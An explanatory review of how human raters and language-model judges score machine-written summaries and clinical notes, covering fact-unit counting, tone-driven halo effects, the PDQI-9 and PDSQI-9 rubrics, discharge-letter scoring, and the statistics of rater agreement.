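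First, one of the authors splits the reference into "atomic content units", which are facts too small to be worth dividing further. The author writes a unit for the main point of each sentence, then one for every other detail. Crowd workers then read a machine's summary and mark each unit as present or absent. The score is the share of units present.

For example, one reference summary says that Chelsea weren't awarded a penalty when Arsenal's goalkeeper, David Ospina, clattered into Oscar inside the box, and that Oscar, a Brazilian, went off at half-time and was replaced by Didier Drogba. It yields nine units, including "David Ospina is a goalkeeper", "Oscar is Brazilian" and "Didier Drogba replaced Oscar". The summary by BRIO, a system trained on this kind of news summary, matched seven of the nine, missing Drogba and the location of the collision. The summary by GPT-3, a general language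 model used without such training, matched three. It called Ospina only "the opposing goalkeeper", and its last sentence was about television pundits who thought the collision deserved a penalty or even a red card. That sentence matched no units because the pundits weren't in the reference.

A summary can raise its score by simply being longer, so there is also a version with a penalty for length:

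adjusted score = share of units present × e^((1 − L)/a)

Here L is the summary's length divided by the reference's length, and the penalty applies only when L is above 1. The constant a, which is 2 for the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, is chosen to remove the correlation between score and length. With a = 2, a summary 1.5 times as long as its reference keeps e^(−0.25), or 78%, of its score.

Counting greatly improved agreement. Alpha was 0.76 for matching units, compared with 0.22 to 0.35 when workers from the same pool rated summaries from 1 to 5.

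But the 0.76 covers only the second step. One person wrote the list for each reference, in two to five minutes, and the workers scored every system against that list. If the list is poor, the scores will be poor even when the workers agree. The method also measures only coverage, so a summary that included all nine facts and invented a tenth would get full marks if it were no longer than the reference. Evaluators of clinical notes have since adopted fact counting, usually with a checklist for each case.

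### Four verdicts on the same summaries

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues also had the workers judge summaries of 100 articles in three other ways. In the first, workers saw only the summary and said how good it seemed. In the second, they read the article and judged whether the summary captured all and only its key points. In the third, they judged how similar the summary's content was to the reference's, without seeing the article.

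| System | Score without the article | Score with the article | Similarity to the reference | Units matched | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.72 | 3.76 | 2.74 | 26.8% | 69.5 |
| BART | 3.58 | 3.52 | 2.93 | 36.7% | 69.5 |
| BRIO | 3.51 | 3.49 | 3.07 | 42.9% | 66.4 |
| T0 | 3.33 | 3.24 | 2.84 | 29.5% | 61.6 |
| Reference summaries | 2.85 | 2.94 | – | – | 54.9 |

GPT-3 is best in the first two columns of scores and worst in the next two. Someone choosing a system would reach opposite conclusions about GPT-3 depending on the raters' instructions.

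The first two columns are almost the same, which is a worse problem. Across 12 systems trained on this kind of news summary, including BART and BRIO, the average scores workers gave with the article correlated at 0.93 with the scores they gave without it. Reading the article hardly changed which systems they preferred, even though they were asked how well the summary covered it. In a small follow-up with four workers, a worker's scores with the article correlated more strongly with the same worker's scores without it (0.40) than with other workers' scores with it (0.19).

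Length explains part of this. Average length correlated at 0.88 with the scores workers gave when shown the article. Some of that may be deserved, since longer summaries have room for more key points, but length also correlated at 0.83 with the scores from workers who couldn't know what the key points were. Length doesn't explain GPT-3's lead over BART, because their summaries were equally long. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues conclude that workers' general preferences about how a summary should read affect their judgement of its content.

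Scores with the article had a correlation of −0.09 with the adjusted unit scores, but this doesn't show that the counts are right and the ratings wrong. The counts reward similarity to a reference, and these references are poor. Many are bullet points from the news site run together into a paragraph, some with links to other stories. SummEval's experts gave them 3.26 for coherence, a lower score than they gave 12 of the 17 systems. A summary that differs from such a reference may be better than it. The correlations are also imprecise because there are only 12 systems and they perform about equally well.

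Evaluators should run the no-article condition as a check. If raters give nearly the same completeness or accuracy scores without the source text, those scores aren't measuring completeness or accuracy.

### Confident wording and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested for a halo effect more directly, by changing how a text sounded and checking whether raters noticed fewer errors. They had several language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Crowd workers then answered yes or no to whether each text contained particular kinds of error. The authors checked about 60 texts in each style themselves to estimate the true error rates.

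| Style | Factual errors: crowd | Factual errors: authors | Contradicts the request: crowd | Contradicts the request: authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

("Contradicts the request" includes a summary that misstates the article, since the article was part of the request.)

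The crowd workers and the authors ranked the three styles in opposite orders. The authors found factual errors in about one in four assertive texts, the highest rate of the three styles, while the crowd workers found them in about one in 45, the lowest rate. The crowd workers trusted the hesitant texts least, although these tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

The authors' figures are shaky because they rest on roughly 6 to 15 factual errors for each style, and because the authors knew what they were testing for. But the crowd's figures matter more for the argument. They would make sense if assertive texts really had fewer errors, but nothing in the authors' checks suggests they do.

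The reason the crowd missed so much is less clear. Workers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for checking a pair of texts for seven kinds of error, and the median pay was just over £13 an hour, which implies they spent less than three minutes on each pair. Few can have looked much up in that time, and tone may have been the best clue they had. Specialists with more time and knowledge would probably miss fewer errors, but this experiment can't show whether they would still miss more of them in confident text.

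An earlier part of the study points to a halo effect unrelated to tone. Hosking and colleagues included some texts that a model had written in response to a different request, such as a guide to making sloe gin when the request was about bicycles. Workers correctly marked these texts down for relevance. They also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, although the mismatch made the texts no less accurate and the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. Raters who had decided that a response was bad seem to have found further faults in it, but only of kinds that are hard to check. They reported no extra repetition or formatting errors, which are easy to see at a glance.

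Checking for specific errors also changed how workers gave overall scores. In almost every case, workers who checked for errors first gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely than workers who saw no list. Workers without a list gave little weight to factual errors and a great deal to whether the model had refused the request. So a rubric can change what raters value, and an overall score at the end of a form isn't independent of the criteria above it.

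### Ratings of newer models

All of these texts came from systems that are now several generations old. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader comparison of models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The sources included news, popular science, Chinese fiction, recorded academic talks and European Union law in 24 languages. Three crowd workers scored each summary from 1 to 5 for informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness. They also ranked six summaries, five by models and one by a person, without knowing which was which.

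The workers ranked the human summary above the model's 66% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, but GPT and Claude summaries scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the human ones on coherence.

This partly conflicts with RoSE, whose workers liked the reference summaries least and preferred longer texts. Here the workers preferred the human summaries, even though these were more compressed than the models'. They also put the same summary ahead on one criterion and behind on another, so a general impression can't have decided every judgment.

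Better references may account for much of the difference. When Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues commissioned new human summaries that no model could have seen in training, the human lead on informativeness and faithfulness grew. The raters were also supervised more closely than SummEval's crowd workers, with practice rounds and continuous checks that alpha stayed at 0.7 or above. That makes the ratings more trustworthy, but the team enforced 0.7 as a minimum, so it can't be compared with the 0.49 that Fabbri and colleagues observed.

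Unlike those in the 2026 study, the raters for *References Matter* (2025) usually scored the four models above the human writers. The raters were three master's students in computational linguistics, who used SummEval's criteria to score summaries of 48 documents. The models were older and weaker than those in the 2026 study, so progress in AI can't explain the conflict, but differences in the documents, human writers or raters could. The students did distinguish between the criteria, giving GPT-4o the highest score for consistency and the lowest for coherence and relevance.

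The definition of an error can also reverse the result. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues ran automatic fact-checks on the popular science summaries. The human summaries scored below the average model when checked against the source article alone, because their writers had added background that wasn't in the article. Their scores recovered when the summaries were checked against outside knowledge.

Later panels distinguished between the criteria, so the older finding that untrained raters blur them seems to reflect those raters and their instructions. The effect of tone is harder to dismiss, because neither of the newer studies varied how confident the summaries sounded. A rater who believes a confidently stated error will score it as high for faithfulness as a true statement.

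## Physician notes: from PDQI-9 to PDSQI-9

Physicians who rate medical notes know their subject better than the crowd workers who rated news summaries, and they can often check a note against the patient's record. Many of them use some version of the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9), a rubric for notes written by doctors. *Assessing Electronic Note Quality Using the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9)* (Stetson, Bakken and colleagues, 2012) reported its first reliability results. Seven of the nine criteria in the PDSQI-9, the rubric for model-written summaries discussed earlier, come from the PDQI-9.

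### Nine adjectives for a doctor's note

The original instrument had 22 items. Lyons, Rojas and colleagues point out in *Validating the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument for Intensive Care Unit–Ward Transfer Notes* that four of them ("brief", "concise", "succinct" and "focused") concerned length, and others overlapped with these. The refined version has nine items: up-to-date, accurate, thorough, useful, organized, comprehensible, succinct, synthesized and consistent. Raters score each from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"), so totals run from 9 to 45. The form describes an ideal note for each adjective but leaves raters to decide what separates a 2 from a 3.

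Stetson and colleagues tested the PDQI-9 on admission notes, progress notes and discharge summaries. Seven directors or assistant directors of training programs provided the gold-standard scores, and a second group of 24 attending physicians or chief residents also rated notes. The intraclass correlation was 0.83. Cronbach's alpha was between 0.87 and 0.94, which with nine items implies an average correlation between items of roughly 0.4 to 0.6.

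The evidence for validity was weaker. Raters also gave each note a single score for their general impression, and Stetson and colleagues compared this with the PDQI-9 total. The correlations for individual notes ranged from −0.678 to 0.856, so for at least one note a higher total went with a worse general impression. The totals did separate the notes with the best and worst general impressions. But both tests compared the scores only with the raters' own opinions, and a physician who likes a note will probably score it well on nine adjectives too.

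### Modified versions

*Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* is an early example of applying the PDQI-9 to machine-written text. It kept all nine items, but one member of the research team did all the scoring, so nobody could measure agreement between raters.

Most other users have changed the list. Lyons and colleagues, who studied the notes residents write when a patient moves from intensive care to a general ward, dropped "accurate" and "up-to-date" because their raters did not have the patients' charts. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, a study of care for US veterans, dropped "useful" because the researchers could not agree on a workable definition of "extremely relevant". Two 2026 papers added an item for freedom from hallucination: *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for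 Interhospital Transfer of Patients* (Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues) and *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes* (Burn, Zwick and colleagues). *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation* rewrote an item, and *Nurse-Led Ambient AI Scribe for Patient Safety Incident Investigation Reports (Project NARRATE)* added one on fairness.

| Text rated | Items dropped | Items added or changed |
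|---|---|---|
| Intensive care transfer notes | Up-to-date, accurate | None |
| Veterans' primary care notes | Up-to-date, useful | 18 separate checks, such as whether the note lists medications |
| AI notes of rehabilitation consultations | Up-to-date | Synthesized (new definition) |
| AI summaries of transfer calls | Up-to-date, synthesized | Free from hallucination |
| AI discharge notes | Up-to-date | Free from hallucination |
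| AI-assisted incident reports | Up-to-date, accurate | Fairness and balance |

All six versions are different, so their totals can't be compared. A total of 33 is close to the maximum of 35 for an intensive care transfer note, but in the discharge-note study, where the maximum is 45, it was the median for the best model. Two of the versions omit "accurate", so a note can get full marks on them even if it is wrong.

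The item "synthesized" has changed most. In the PDQI-9 it means that a note reflects the author's understanding of the patient and ability to plan care, which doesn't suit a note written by an AI scribe. The rehabilitation study therefore asked clinicians whether the note reflected their own understanding of the patient. Burn and colleagues call the item "syntheticism" and credit their best model with a "less synthetic tone", which sounds like a judgement of whether the text seemed artificial. They also list "comprehensiveness" where the PDQI-9 has "comprehensible", although their results use the original word, so it is unclear whether the nine physicians were scoring completeness or clarity.

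### Building the PDSQI-9

The changes in the PDSQI-9 came from a more systematic, semi-Delphi process. In a Delphi process, experts comment on a draft, the organizers revise it, and the experts respond again until they largely agree. Over three rounds, nine panellists dropped "up-to-date" and "consistent" and added "cited" and "stigmatizing".

| Criterion | Ideal under the PDQI-9 | Ideal under the PDSQI-9 |
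|---|---|---|
| Up-to-date | Has the latest results and recommendations | Dropped |
| Accurate | True, with no incorrect information | True to the source notes |
| Thorough | Covers every issue of importance to the patient | Omits nothing pertinent to the clinician reading it |
| Useful | Extremely relevant, with useful information or analysis | Relevant to that clinician, in the right amount of detail |
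| Organized | Structured to show the patient's clinical course | Claims in a logical order and in logical groups |
| Comprehensible | Clear and unambiguous | Clear, in language familiar to that clinician |
| Succinct | Brief, without redundancy | Brief, without redundancy |
| Synthesized | Shows the author's understanding and ability to plan care | Connects the facts into an overall clinical picture |
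| Consistent | No part ignores or contradicts another | Dropped |
| Cited | – | Each claim points to the right source note |
| Stigmatizing | – | No stigmatizing language |

The anchors also differ, since only the PDSQI-9's include counts of errors and omissions. The PDSQI-9 also specifies the intended reader, because a summary that is thorough for a surgeon may leave out facts that a neurologist needs from the same record.

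Hallucinations are scored under "accurate", whether the model distorted a fact from the notes or made one up. In the versions with a separate hallucination item, an invented drug can lower a summary's score on both that item and "accurate".

Dropping "consistent" leaves no criterion that clearly covers contradictions repeated from the source notes. For example, if one note says that a patient has stopped taking a blood thinner and another says that the patient still takes it, a summary that repeats both statements is true to the notes. Usually, though, a summary that contradicts itself also contradicts its sources, so it loses points for accuracy.

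### What the validation figures mean

For the validation, models summarized notes from three to five earlier encounters for a clinician about to see the patient. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes 200 such summaries for clinicians in primary care, surgery, emergency medicine, neurology and other specialties. Seven physicians completed 779 evaluations at about 10 minutes each, or roughly 130 hours of work.

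The physicians distinguished between the criteria to some extent, but a summary that did well on one tended to do well on the rest. Cronbach's alpha was 0.879, which corresponds to an average correlation between criteria of about 0.45. The developers' factor analysis found four factors, labeled organization, clarity, accuracy and utility, that together explained 58% of the variance. If every pair of criteria correlated at 0.45, a single underlying quality would explain 45% of the variance, so the other three factors may add only about 13 percentage points.

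The ICC of 0.867 for the average of five raters corresponds, as shown earlier, to about 0.57 for one physician. By the same formula, two physicians would reach about 0.72 and three about 0.80. Mistakes are probably most dangerous on accuracy, which has a published ICC of 0.791. If that figure also averages five raters, the ICC for one physician would be only about 0.43.

The published 95% confidence interval for the overall ICC, 0.867 to 0.868, is too narrow to reflect sampling uncertainty. With 200 summaries and five raters, an interval about 0.05 wide would be more plausible.

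The deliberately bad summaries also raised these figures by making the texts differ more. Suppose the true scores of ordinary summaries have a variance of 0.25 and each physician's errors have a variance of 0.5. One physician's reliability is then 0.25/0.75, or 0.33. Adding an equal number of bad summaries that score two points lower on average increases the variance of the true scores by 1. Reliability rises to 1.25/1.75, or 0.71, although the physicians rate no better than before.

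A rubric that can't detect bad summaries is useless, so it makes sense to include them, and the PDSQI-9 scores did separate the two groups. But a hospital that has already chosen a good model needs to tell that model's better summaries from its worse ones, which is harder. For that purpose, even 0.57 for one physician may be too high.

### When most summaries get top marks

Wrenn and colleagues ran a study without the bad summaries. When a small hospital has a patient with a severe heart attack, a doctor there often phones a cardiologist at a larger one to arrange a transfer. The physicians who treat the patient on arrival usually can't hear that call. The researchers transcribed 31 calls from 2024 and had GPT-4o summarize each one. Two of seven residents listened to each recording and scored the summary on eight criteria.

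The average score was 4.6 out of 5, and 371 of the 496 ratings were 5s. Paired raters gave the same score 62% of the time, but raters who gave 5s just as often without listening to any calls would match on about 58% to 62% of scores, depending on how they spread the rest. The mean weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and gives partial credit for near misses, was only 0.19.

That 0.19 is not directly comparable with the PDSQI-9's 0.575. No two residents shared more than two calls, so each pair's kappa uses at most 16 pairs of scores. These kappas ranged from −0.23 to 1. With so few calls per pair, they mostly reflect whether two residents agreed on which criteria a summary did worst on, rather than on which summaries were worst.

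A ceiling effect is not the only reason physicians disagree, though. In the study by Burn and colleagues, nine Swiss physicians scored 150 discharge notes by three models, some of them given examples or extra training. The median totals for the different set-ups ranged from 28 to 33 out of 45, which left plenty of room at the top. The physicians also had written instructions and all the relevant clinical information. Krippendorff's alpha was still only 0.326. (Burn and colleagues also report a Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings, of 0.009. That figure is hard to interpret, because nine raters who ranked the notes at random would average about 0.11.)

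Some of the disagreement about the transfer calls came from one resident, who gave the lower average score on four of the five summaries with the worst agreement and was one of the two raters on the fifth. The resident may have been harsh, but wrote very thorough comments, often about missing information that could have changed the patient's treatment. If those comments were right, the problem was that the other raters were too lenient. They knew that a model had written the summaries and what the researchers hoped to show.

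The hallucination item penalized reasonable inferences, because the residents had to mark down anything they couldn't verify in the recording. In one call, the referring doctor mentioned confusion and a history of cirrhosis, and the model inferred hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by liver failure. Raters counted this as a hallucination. They did the same when the model inferred from the vital signs that a patient was stable, even though the prompt had asked for information about stability. Wrenn and colleagues had also removed "synthesized", the criterion most likely to reward such inferences, so the model had no obvious way to gain points for a good one.

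Other errors were more serious. Several times the referring doctor said a drug was ready or under consideration, but the summary listed it as given. On this form, that error and the correct inference about the liver both lower the same score. Wrenn and colleagues suggest rating fabrications and valid inferences separately.

### Whether the score predicts a usable note

None of these studies tested whether physicians could act on a high-scoring text. Lyons and colleagues came closer by asking 24 physicians whether they could manage a patient with the note alone if someone called them for help. Each physician answered yes or no for the same 12 intensive care transfer notes and also scored them on seven PDQI-9 items. The notes came from three hospitals, and residents wrote them all in 2019, before language models could have contributed.

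The total score had a moderate correlation of 0.48 with the answer (0.49 in one part of the paper). The correlation is probably inflated, because the same physician gave both judgements in one sitting and a general liking for a note would have raised both.

The notes at the extremes fit the scores well, but those in the middle don't:

| Note | Words | Average score (7 to 35) | Physicians who could manage with it alone |
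|---|---|---|---|
| A | 637 | 19.1 | 33% |
| C | 148 | 20.9 | 33% |
| F | 262 | 24.7 | 88% |
| G | 943 | 25.0 | 58% |
| H | 435 | 25.2 | 92% |
| J | 2,133 | 26.0 | 83% |
| L | 1,054 | 30.1 | 100% |

Notes G and H have almost the same average score, but ten physicians would have needed more information than G provided, compared with two for H. The average score evidently doesn't measure something that matters to a doctor on call.

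Succinctness may have weakened the total score as a predictor of usability, since it showed no relation to usability (P = 0.76). Note F was usable at 262 words and note J at 2,133. Lyons and colleagues suggest that brevity helps for some patients but hurts for those with long, complicated stays. The other six items correlated with usability at 0.25 to 0.51, so the best single item predicted it about as well as the total of all seven. The missing "accurate" and "up-to-date" items might have improved the total, but only if the raters could have consulted the charts.

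The study also reports a high ICC of 0.89, but this is for the average of 24 physicians. For one physician, the same formula as before gives about 0.25. On a scale from 7 to 35, one physician gave Note A a total of 8 points and another gave it 33. Averaging 24 physicians' scores produces a stable result, but hospitals won't have 24 physicians read every note.

### Language models as raters

A language model can apply a rubric far more cheaply than physicians can. Croxford and colleagues gave several models the same notes, summaries and PDSQI-9 instructions that the physicians had received. They tested these LLM judges on 40 of the 200 summaries, comparing each judge's median score over seven runs with the median of the seven physicians' scores. The best judge was o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model that later models have since overtaken. With five worked examples in its prompt, it took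 22 seconds and cost about five cents per summary. Its agreement with the physicians was 0.818 by ICC, 0.677 by Krippendorff's alpha and 0.826 by Gwet's AC2.

The first two figures may differ for the same reason as before. If the ICC again describes an average, here of the judge and the physician panel, the formula gives 0.69 for either one alone, which is close to the alpha. A single physician with a reliability of 0.57 should correlate at about 0.7 with the average score of seven colleagues, and a second panel of seven physicians at about 0.9. By this rough estimate, o3-mini agreed with the panel about as well as one more physician would have.

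Croxford and colleagues also replaced one of the physicians with o3-mini and found no significant change in the ICC. This is a weak test, because if a single physician's reliability is 0.57, replacing one of seven with someone who scores at random would lower the reliability of the average only from about 0.90 to 0.83.

Another limitation is that the ICC probably pools the scores for all the criteria, since its confidence interval, 0.772 to 0.854, is too narrow for 40 summaries. If so, a judge can get a higher ICC by matching which criteria generally score high or low, even if its scores don't distinguish better summaries from worse ones. On a second task, listing a patient's current diagnoses, the ICC was 0.710.

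The choice of model made a large difference. For one summary, the physicians' median score for synthesis was 2. The o3-mini judge also gave a 2, because the summary grouped its facts loosely and didn't prioritize them for the emergency physician reading it. GPT-4o gave a 5, citing good integration. Having several models discuss a score did not help. On another summary, o3-mini alone gave organization a 3, matching the physicians' median, because an event was out of sequence. When two copies discussed the summary under the direction of a third, both rated the chronological order as good, and the final score was 5.

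Burn and colleagues had much less success with a different judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, and their modified PDQI-9. They counted how often two raters preferred the same model's discharge note, which would be 50% by chance. Pairs of physicians agreed 62% to 74% of the time, but the judge agreed with individual physicians only 46% to 58% of the time. The physicians' low alpha doesn't explain this result, because they shared some view of which notes were better and the judge's preferences mostly didn't match it.

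A judge can also apply a criterion strictly and still measure the wrong thing. In *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients*, Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues (2026), who work for a company that makes a cancer care app, had a Mistral model score 103 of the app's summaries. Completeness scores varied more than those for any other quality, and some summaries scored 0. When the team inspected the low scorers, they found that the main reason was that the summary did not repeat the patient's name after the first sentence. The clinicians in the study used a different rubric, so the team could not compare the two sets of scores directly.

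When physicians disagree, even a judge that matches their median perfectly may be wrong. The median doesn't reflect a lone physician's low score for a dangerous omission, and a model chosen for its agreement with the median will tend not to penalize the omission either. With the transfer calls, such a judge's scores would probably have been closer to the lenient majority's than to the one strict resident's. Agreement statistics can't show whether the majority or the resident was right, but the resident named specific missing facts, which someone could check against the recordings.

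## Discharge letters rated on content, structure and language

Some rubrics for medical letters use the three headings of content, structure and language instead of long lists of criteria. This division comes from essay marking, where researchers were trying by 1961 to explain why readers disagree so much about the same essay.

In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) had 53 readers grade 300 papers by college freshmen on a nine-point scale, without telling them what to look for. The readers included English teachers, scientists, editors, lawyers and business executives. Every paper received at least five different grades, and 94% received seven or more. A few unusual readers among the 53 could produce that spread, so the median correlation between two readers, 0.31, is a better measure of how much they disagreed. With that correlation, seven readers'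 grades would have to be averaged to reach a reliability of 0.75.

Factor analysis revealed five "schools of thought" among the readers, who differed in whether they cared most about ideas, organization, wording, style, or mechanics such as spelling and punctuation. But each reader gave a paper only one grade, so the factors describe how readers differ. They don't show that one reader can score the five qualities separately, which later rubrics require.

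One of these is the ESL Composition Profile, which Jacobs and colleagues published in 1981 for learners of English. *Investigating Students' Metacognitive Experiences* gives its weights as 30% for content, 20% for organization, 25% for language use (mainly grammar), 20% for vocabulary and 5% for mechanics. The last three all concern language and make up half the total. In an updated version in *Effects of structured small-group student talk as collaborative prewriting discussions*, content scores run from 13 to 30 and language use scores from 5 to 25. Language use can therefore change the total by up to 20 points and content by only 17, even though content has the larger official weight.

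### Twelve items for a discharge letter

In *Quality Assessment of Physician Discharge Summaries*, Bentheim, Fehring and colleagues (2026) rated the content, structure and language of letters that German hospitals send to a patient's outpatient doctor. Physicians wrote all the letters, so the study provides no direct evidence about language models.

The criteria came from the people who receive such letters. *What do readers need?* (Unnewehr, Siemen and colleagues, 2025) reports telephone interviews from 2018 in which 106 outpatient physicians rated the importance of 43 features. Discharge diagnoses had the highest average rating (4.76), followed by prompt arrival (4.58) and the plan for further treatment and tests (4.52). Correct spelling averaged 3.64 and layout 3.01. General practitioners rated spelling lower than specialists did (3.35 against 3.88) and changes in medication higher (4.44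 against 4.14), so no single set of weights suits both groups.

Bentheim and colleagues dropped 12 of the 43 criteria because they were mostly administrative, mattered little to clinical decisions or were hard to judge from the letter alone. They merged the other 31 into 12 items and tried a draft on six letters. They did this among themselves, without an independent panel.

The rubric is practical because it covers only what a rater can see in the letter. That limit also means it has no item named for prompt arrival, which recipients ranked second. And because raters don't have the patient's record, a letter with a plausible but wrong diagnosis can get full marks.

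Raters score each item from 0 to 4, and the total is a weighted sum of these scores. An item's weight is the physicians' average rating of its importance divided by the standard deviation (SD) of those ratings. An item with an average of 4 and an SD of 0.5 gets a weight of 8, while one with the same average and an SD of 1 gets a weight of 4. The weights therefore favor items whose importance physicians agreed on.

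| Domain | Items, with their share of the maximum total | Domain's share | Share with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Diagnoses (16%), plan after discharge (14%), allergies (10%), clinical course (8%), condition at discharge (8%), medication (8%), admission (7%), findings (5%) | 77% | 67% |
| Structure | Layout (4%), contact and organization (4%) | 8% | 17% |
| Language | Spelling and grammar (8%), language (7%) | 15% | 17% |

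(The grouping here is an inference from the names of the items, but it reproduces both of the average totals in the study.)

Spelling and grammar count for almost as much as medication. A letter with 0 for medication and full marks on everything else would still score 92%.

The weights also don't match the averages and SDs printed beside them. For diagnoses, 4.91 divided by 0.31 is 15.8, but the printed weight is 7.80. The earlier survey's average of 4.76 would give 7.80 with an SD of 0.61, so the weights may come from the survey's original data and the printed columns may be wrong.

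In this sample, the weighting made little difference overall. Weighted and unweighted totals correlated at 0.975, and the average was 79.1% without weights and 77.3% with them, since the eight content items dominate the total either way. However, one letter's score changed by 4.7 points, nearly one SD of the unweighted totals (5.0).

### Five physicians and 20 letters

Bentheim and colleagues randomly selected 20 internal medicine letters that three general practices had received in 2025. The letters came from 12 hospitals. A resident, two general practitioners, a chief physician and a professor each rated every letter, using written definitions but without a training session.

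| Domain | Average score | Krippendorff's alpha | Gwet's AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 77.0% | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| Structure | 80.0% | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Language | 86.8% | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Overall | 79.1% | 0.45 | 0.76 |

The two coefficients rank the domains in opposite orders. Measured by alpha, the physicians agreed moderately about content and not at all about language, but measured by AC2, they agreed most about language.

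Even the alpha for content may overstate how well the physicians agreed, because it pools scores for different items. The ICC for the o3-mini judge probably pooled them too. The physicians could raise the alpha just by agreeing that letters generally cover diagnoses better than allergies. Content has eight items that can differ in this way, while language has only two.

The physicians also differed in strictness, with average totals that ranged from 74.8% to 87.3%.

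### Why alpha and AC2 disagree

Suppose two physicians each pass or fail 100 letters. They both pass 90 and disagree on the other 10. They agree on 90% of the letters but never fail the same one.

Alpha estimates chance agreement from the pooled marks. The physicians gave 190 passes and 10 fails, so 95% of the marks are passes. Two marks drawn at random would match 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time. The physicians agreed 90% of the time, slightly less than chance, so alpha is (0.90 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about −0.05.

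Gwet's coefficient instead assumes that raters agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing, and that they rarely guess when nearly all the marks are the same. For two categories, the estimate of chance agreement is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of passes. That gives 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5%, so the coefficient is (0.90 − 0.095)/(1 − 0.095) = 0.89. This version is called AC1, while AC2 gives partial credit for near misses. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* relays Gwet's objection that the usual correction estimates chance agreement from all the ratings, although most of them weren't made by chance.

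Changing a few marks shows what each coefficient responds to.

| Both pass | Only one passes | Both fail | Agreement | Alpha | Gwet's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 90% | −0.05 | 0.89 |
| 90 | 5 | 5 | 95% | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| 45 | 10 | 45 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

When the physicians fail five of the same letters, alpha rises from −0.05 to 0.64 because their marks now help to identify the bad letters, while Gwet's coefficient barely changes. The two coefficients are equal when passes and fails are equally common.

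A high AC2 means that a second physician would probably give a letter a similar score, so a department can use it to check whether its letters are generally acceptable. To pick out the worst letters, the department needs a decent alpha, because a high alpha means that the scores separate some letters from others.

Partial credit makes a high AC2 even easier to reach. With the weights that Bentheim and colleagues used, a 3 and a 4 count as 94% agreement. Suppose five physicians rated each letter 3 or 4 by coin toss, without reading it. Their average score would be 87.5%, with an alpha of about 0 and an AC2 of about 0.94. The real figures for language were 86.8%, 0.02 and 0.88. The real physicians presumably read the letters, but these figures are no evidence that reading helped them tell the letters apart on language.

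Evaluations of AI-written text have the same problem. In *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter*, two doctors checked GPT-4's simplified version of an Italian letter. They agreed on 81.8% of their accuracy judgements, yet Cohen's kappa was 0.00. Kappa is zero whenever one rater gives everything the same mark and the other doesn't. *Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Model Interfaces in Third Molar Surgery* reports no kappa for one criterion because both raters put all 120 answers in the same category, which made the formula zero divided by zero.

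Some researchers choose Gwet's coefficients in advance to avoid this, as in *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots*. This choice is reasonable if they also publish how often raters used each score. Without those frequencies, a reader can't tell whether an AC2 of 0.88 reflects careful judgement or is what chance would have produced.

### What a language score can still show

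Even when almost every letter scores well on language, the score can show that a hospital with letters like these would do better to work on missing content than on grammar. But language is close to a constant in the total, adding about 13 of its 15 points to a typical letter.

The 20 letters also can't show whether the physicians would notice a badly written one, since there may not have been any. Mixing in a few deliberately garbled letters would test that.

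Language scores are more informative when the writers differ more, as they do in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026). Three undergraduates in Korean language and literature scored six essays by schoolchildren and 24 by older language models, including GPT-4o. The rubric gave 40 points to content, 10 to organization and 50 to expression. The models' essays averaged 71.8 and the children's 53.4.

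Spelling and formal tone together accounted for 8.2 points of that 18.4-point gap. All 72 spelling ratings for the models' essays were the maximum, so spelling distinguished those essays from the children's but not from each other. The children did better on creative content and natural Korean phrasing, but the readers hardly agreed on those criteria, with single-reader ICCs of 0.19 and 0.09.

The gap depends partly on the weights. Expression counts for 10 of 45 points in the official Korean framework, but for half the total in the readers' adaptation of it. The models still led on content and organization, so different weights would probably shrink the gap without reversing it. A bigger worry is that the readers wrote the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier batch came from models, and they guessed the source of each new essay while scoring it. Those guesses may have affected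 the scores.

Language scores vary even less for medical text written by current models. In *Evaluation of ChatGPT-Generated Simplifications of Shoulder MRI Reports*, three experts rated 100 shoulder scan reports that ChatGPT had put into plain language. Each expert gave at least 98 of the reports a 4 or 5 out of 5 for understandability. Between 90 and 99 reports, depending on the expert, received a 4 or 5 for completeness.

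### Letters and summaries by GPT-4o

Rattananan (2025), in *Completeness and Quality of Neurology Referral Letters*, used nearly the same three domains to rate generated letters, though these were referrals from a family doctor to a specialist. GPT-4o wrote ten letters for each of five invented patients. Completeness averaged 87%, structure 90% and language 91.6%, so the domains ranked in the same order as for the German physicians' letters.

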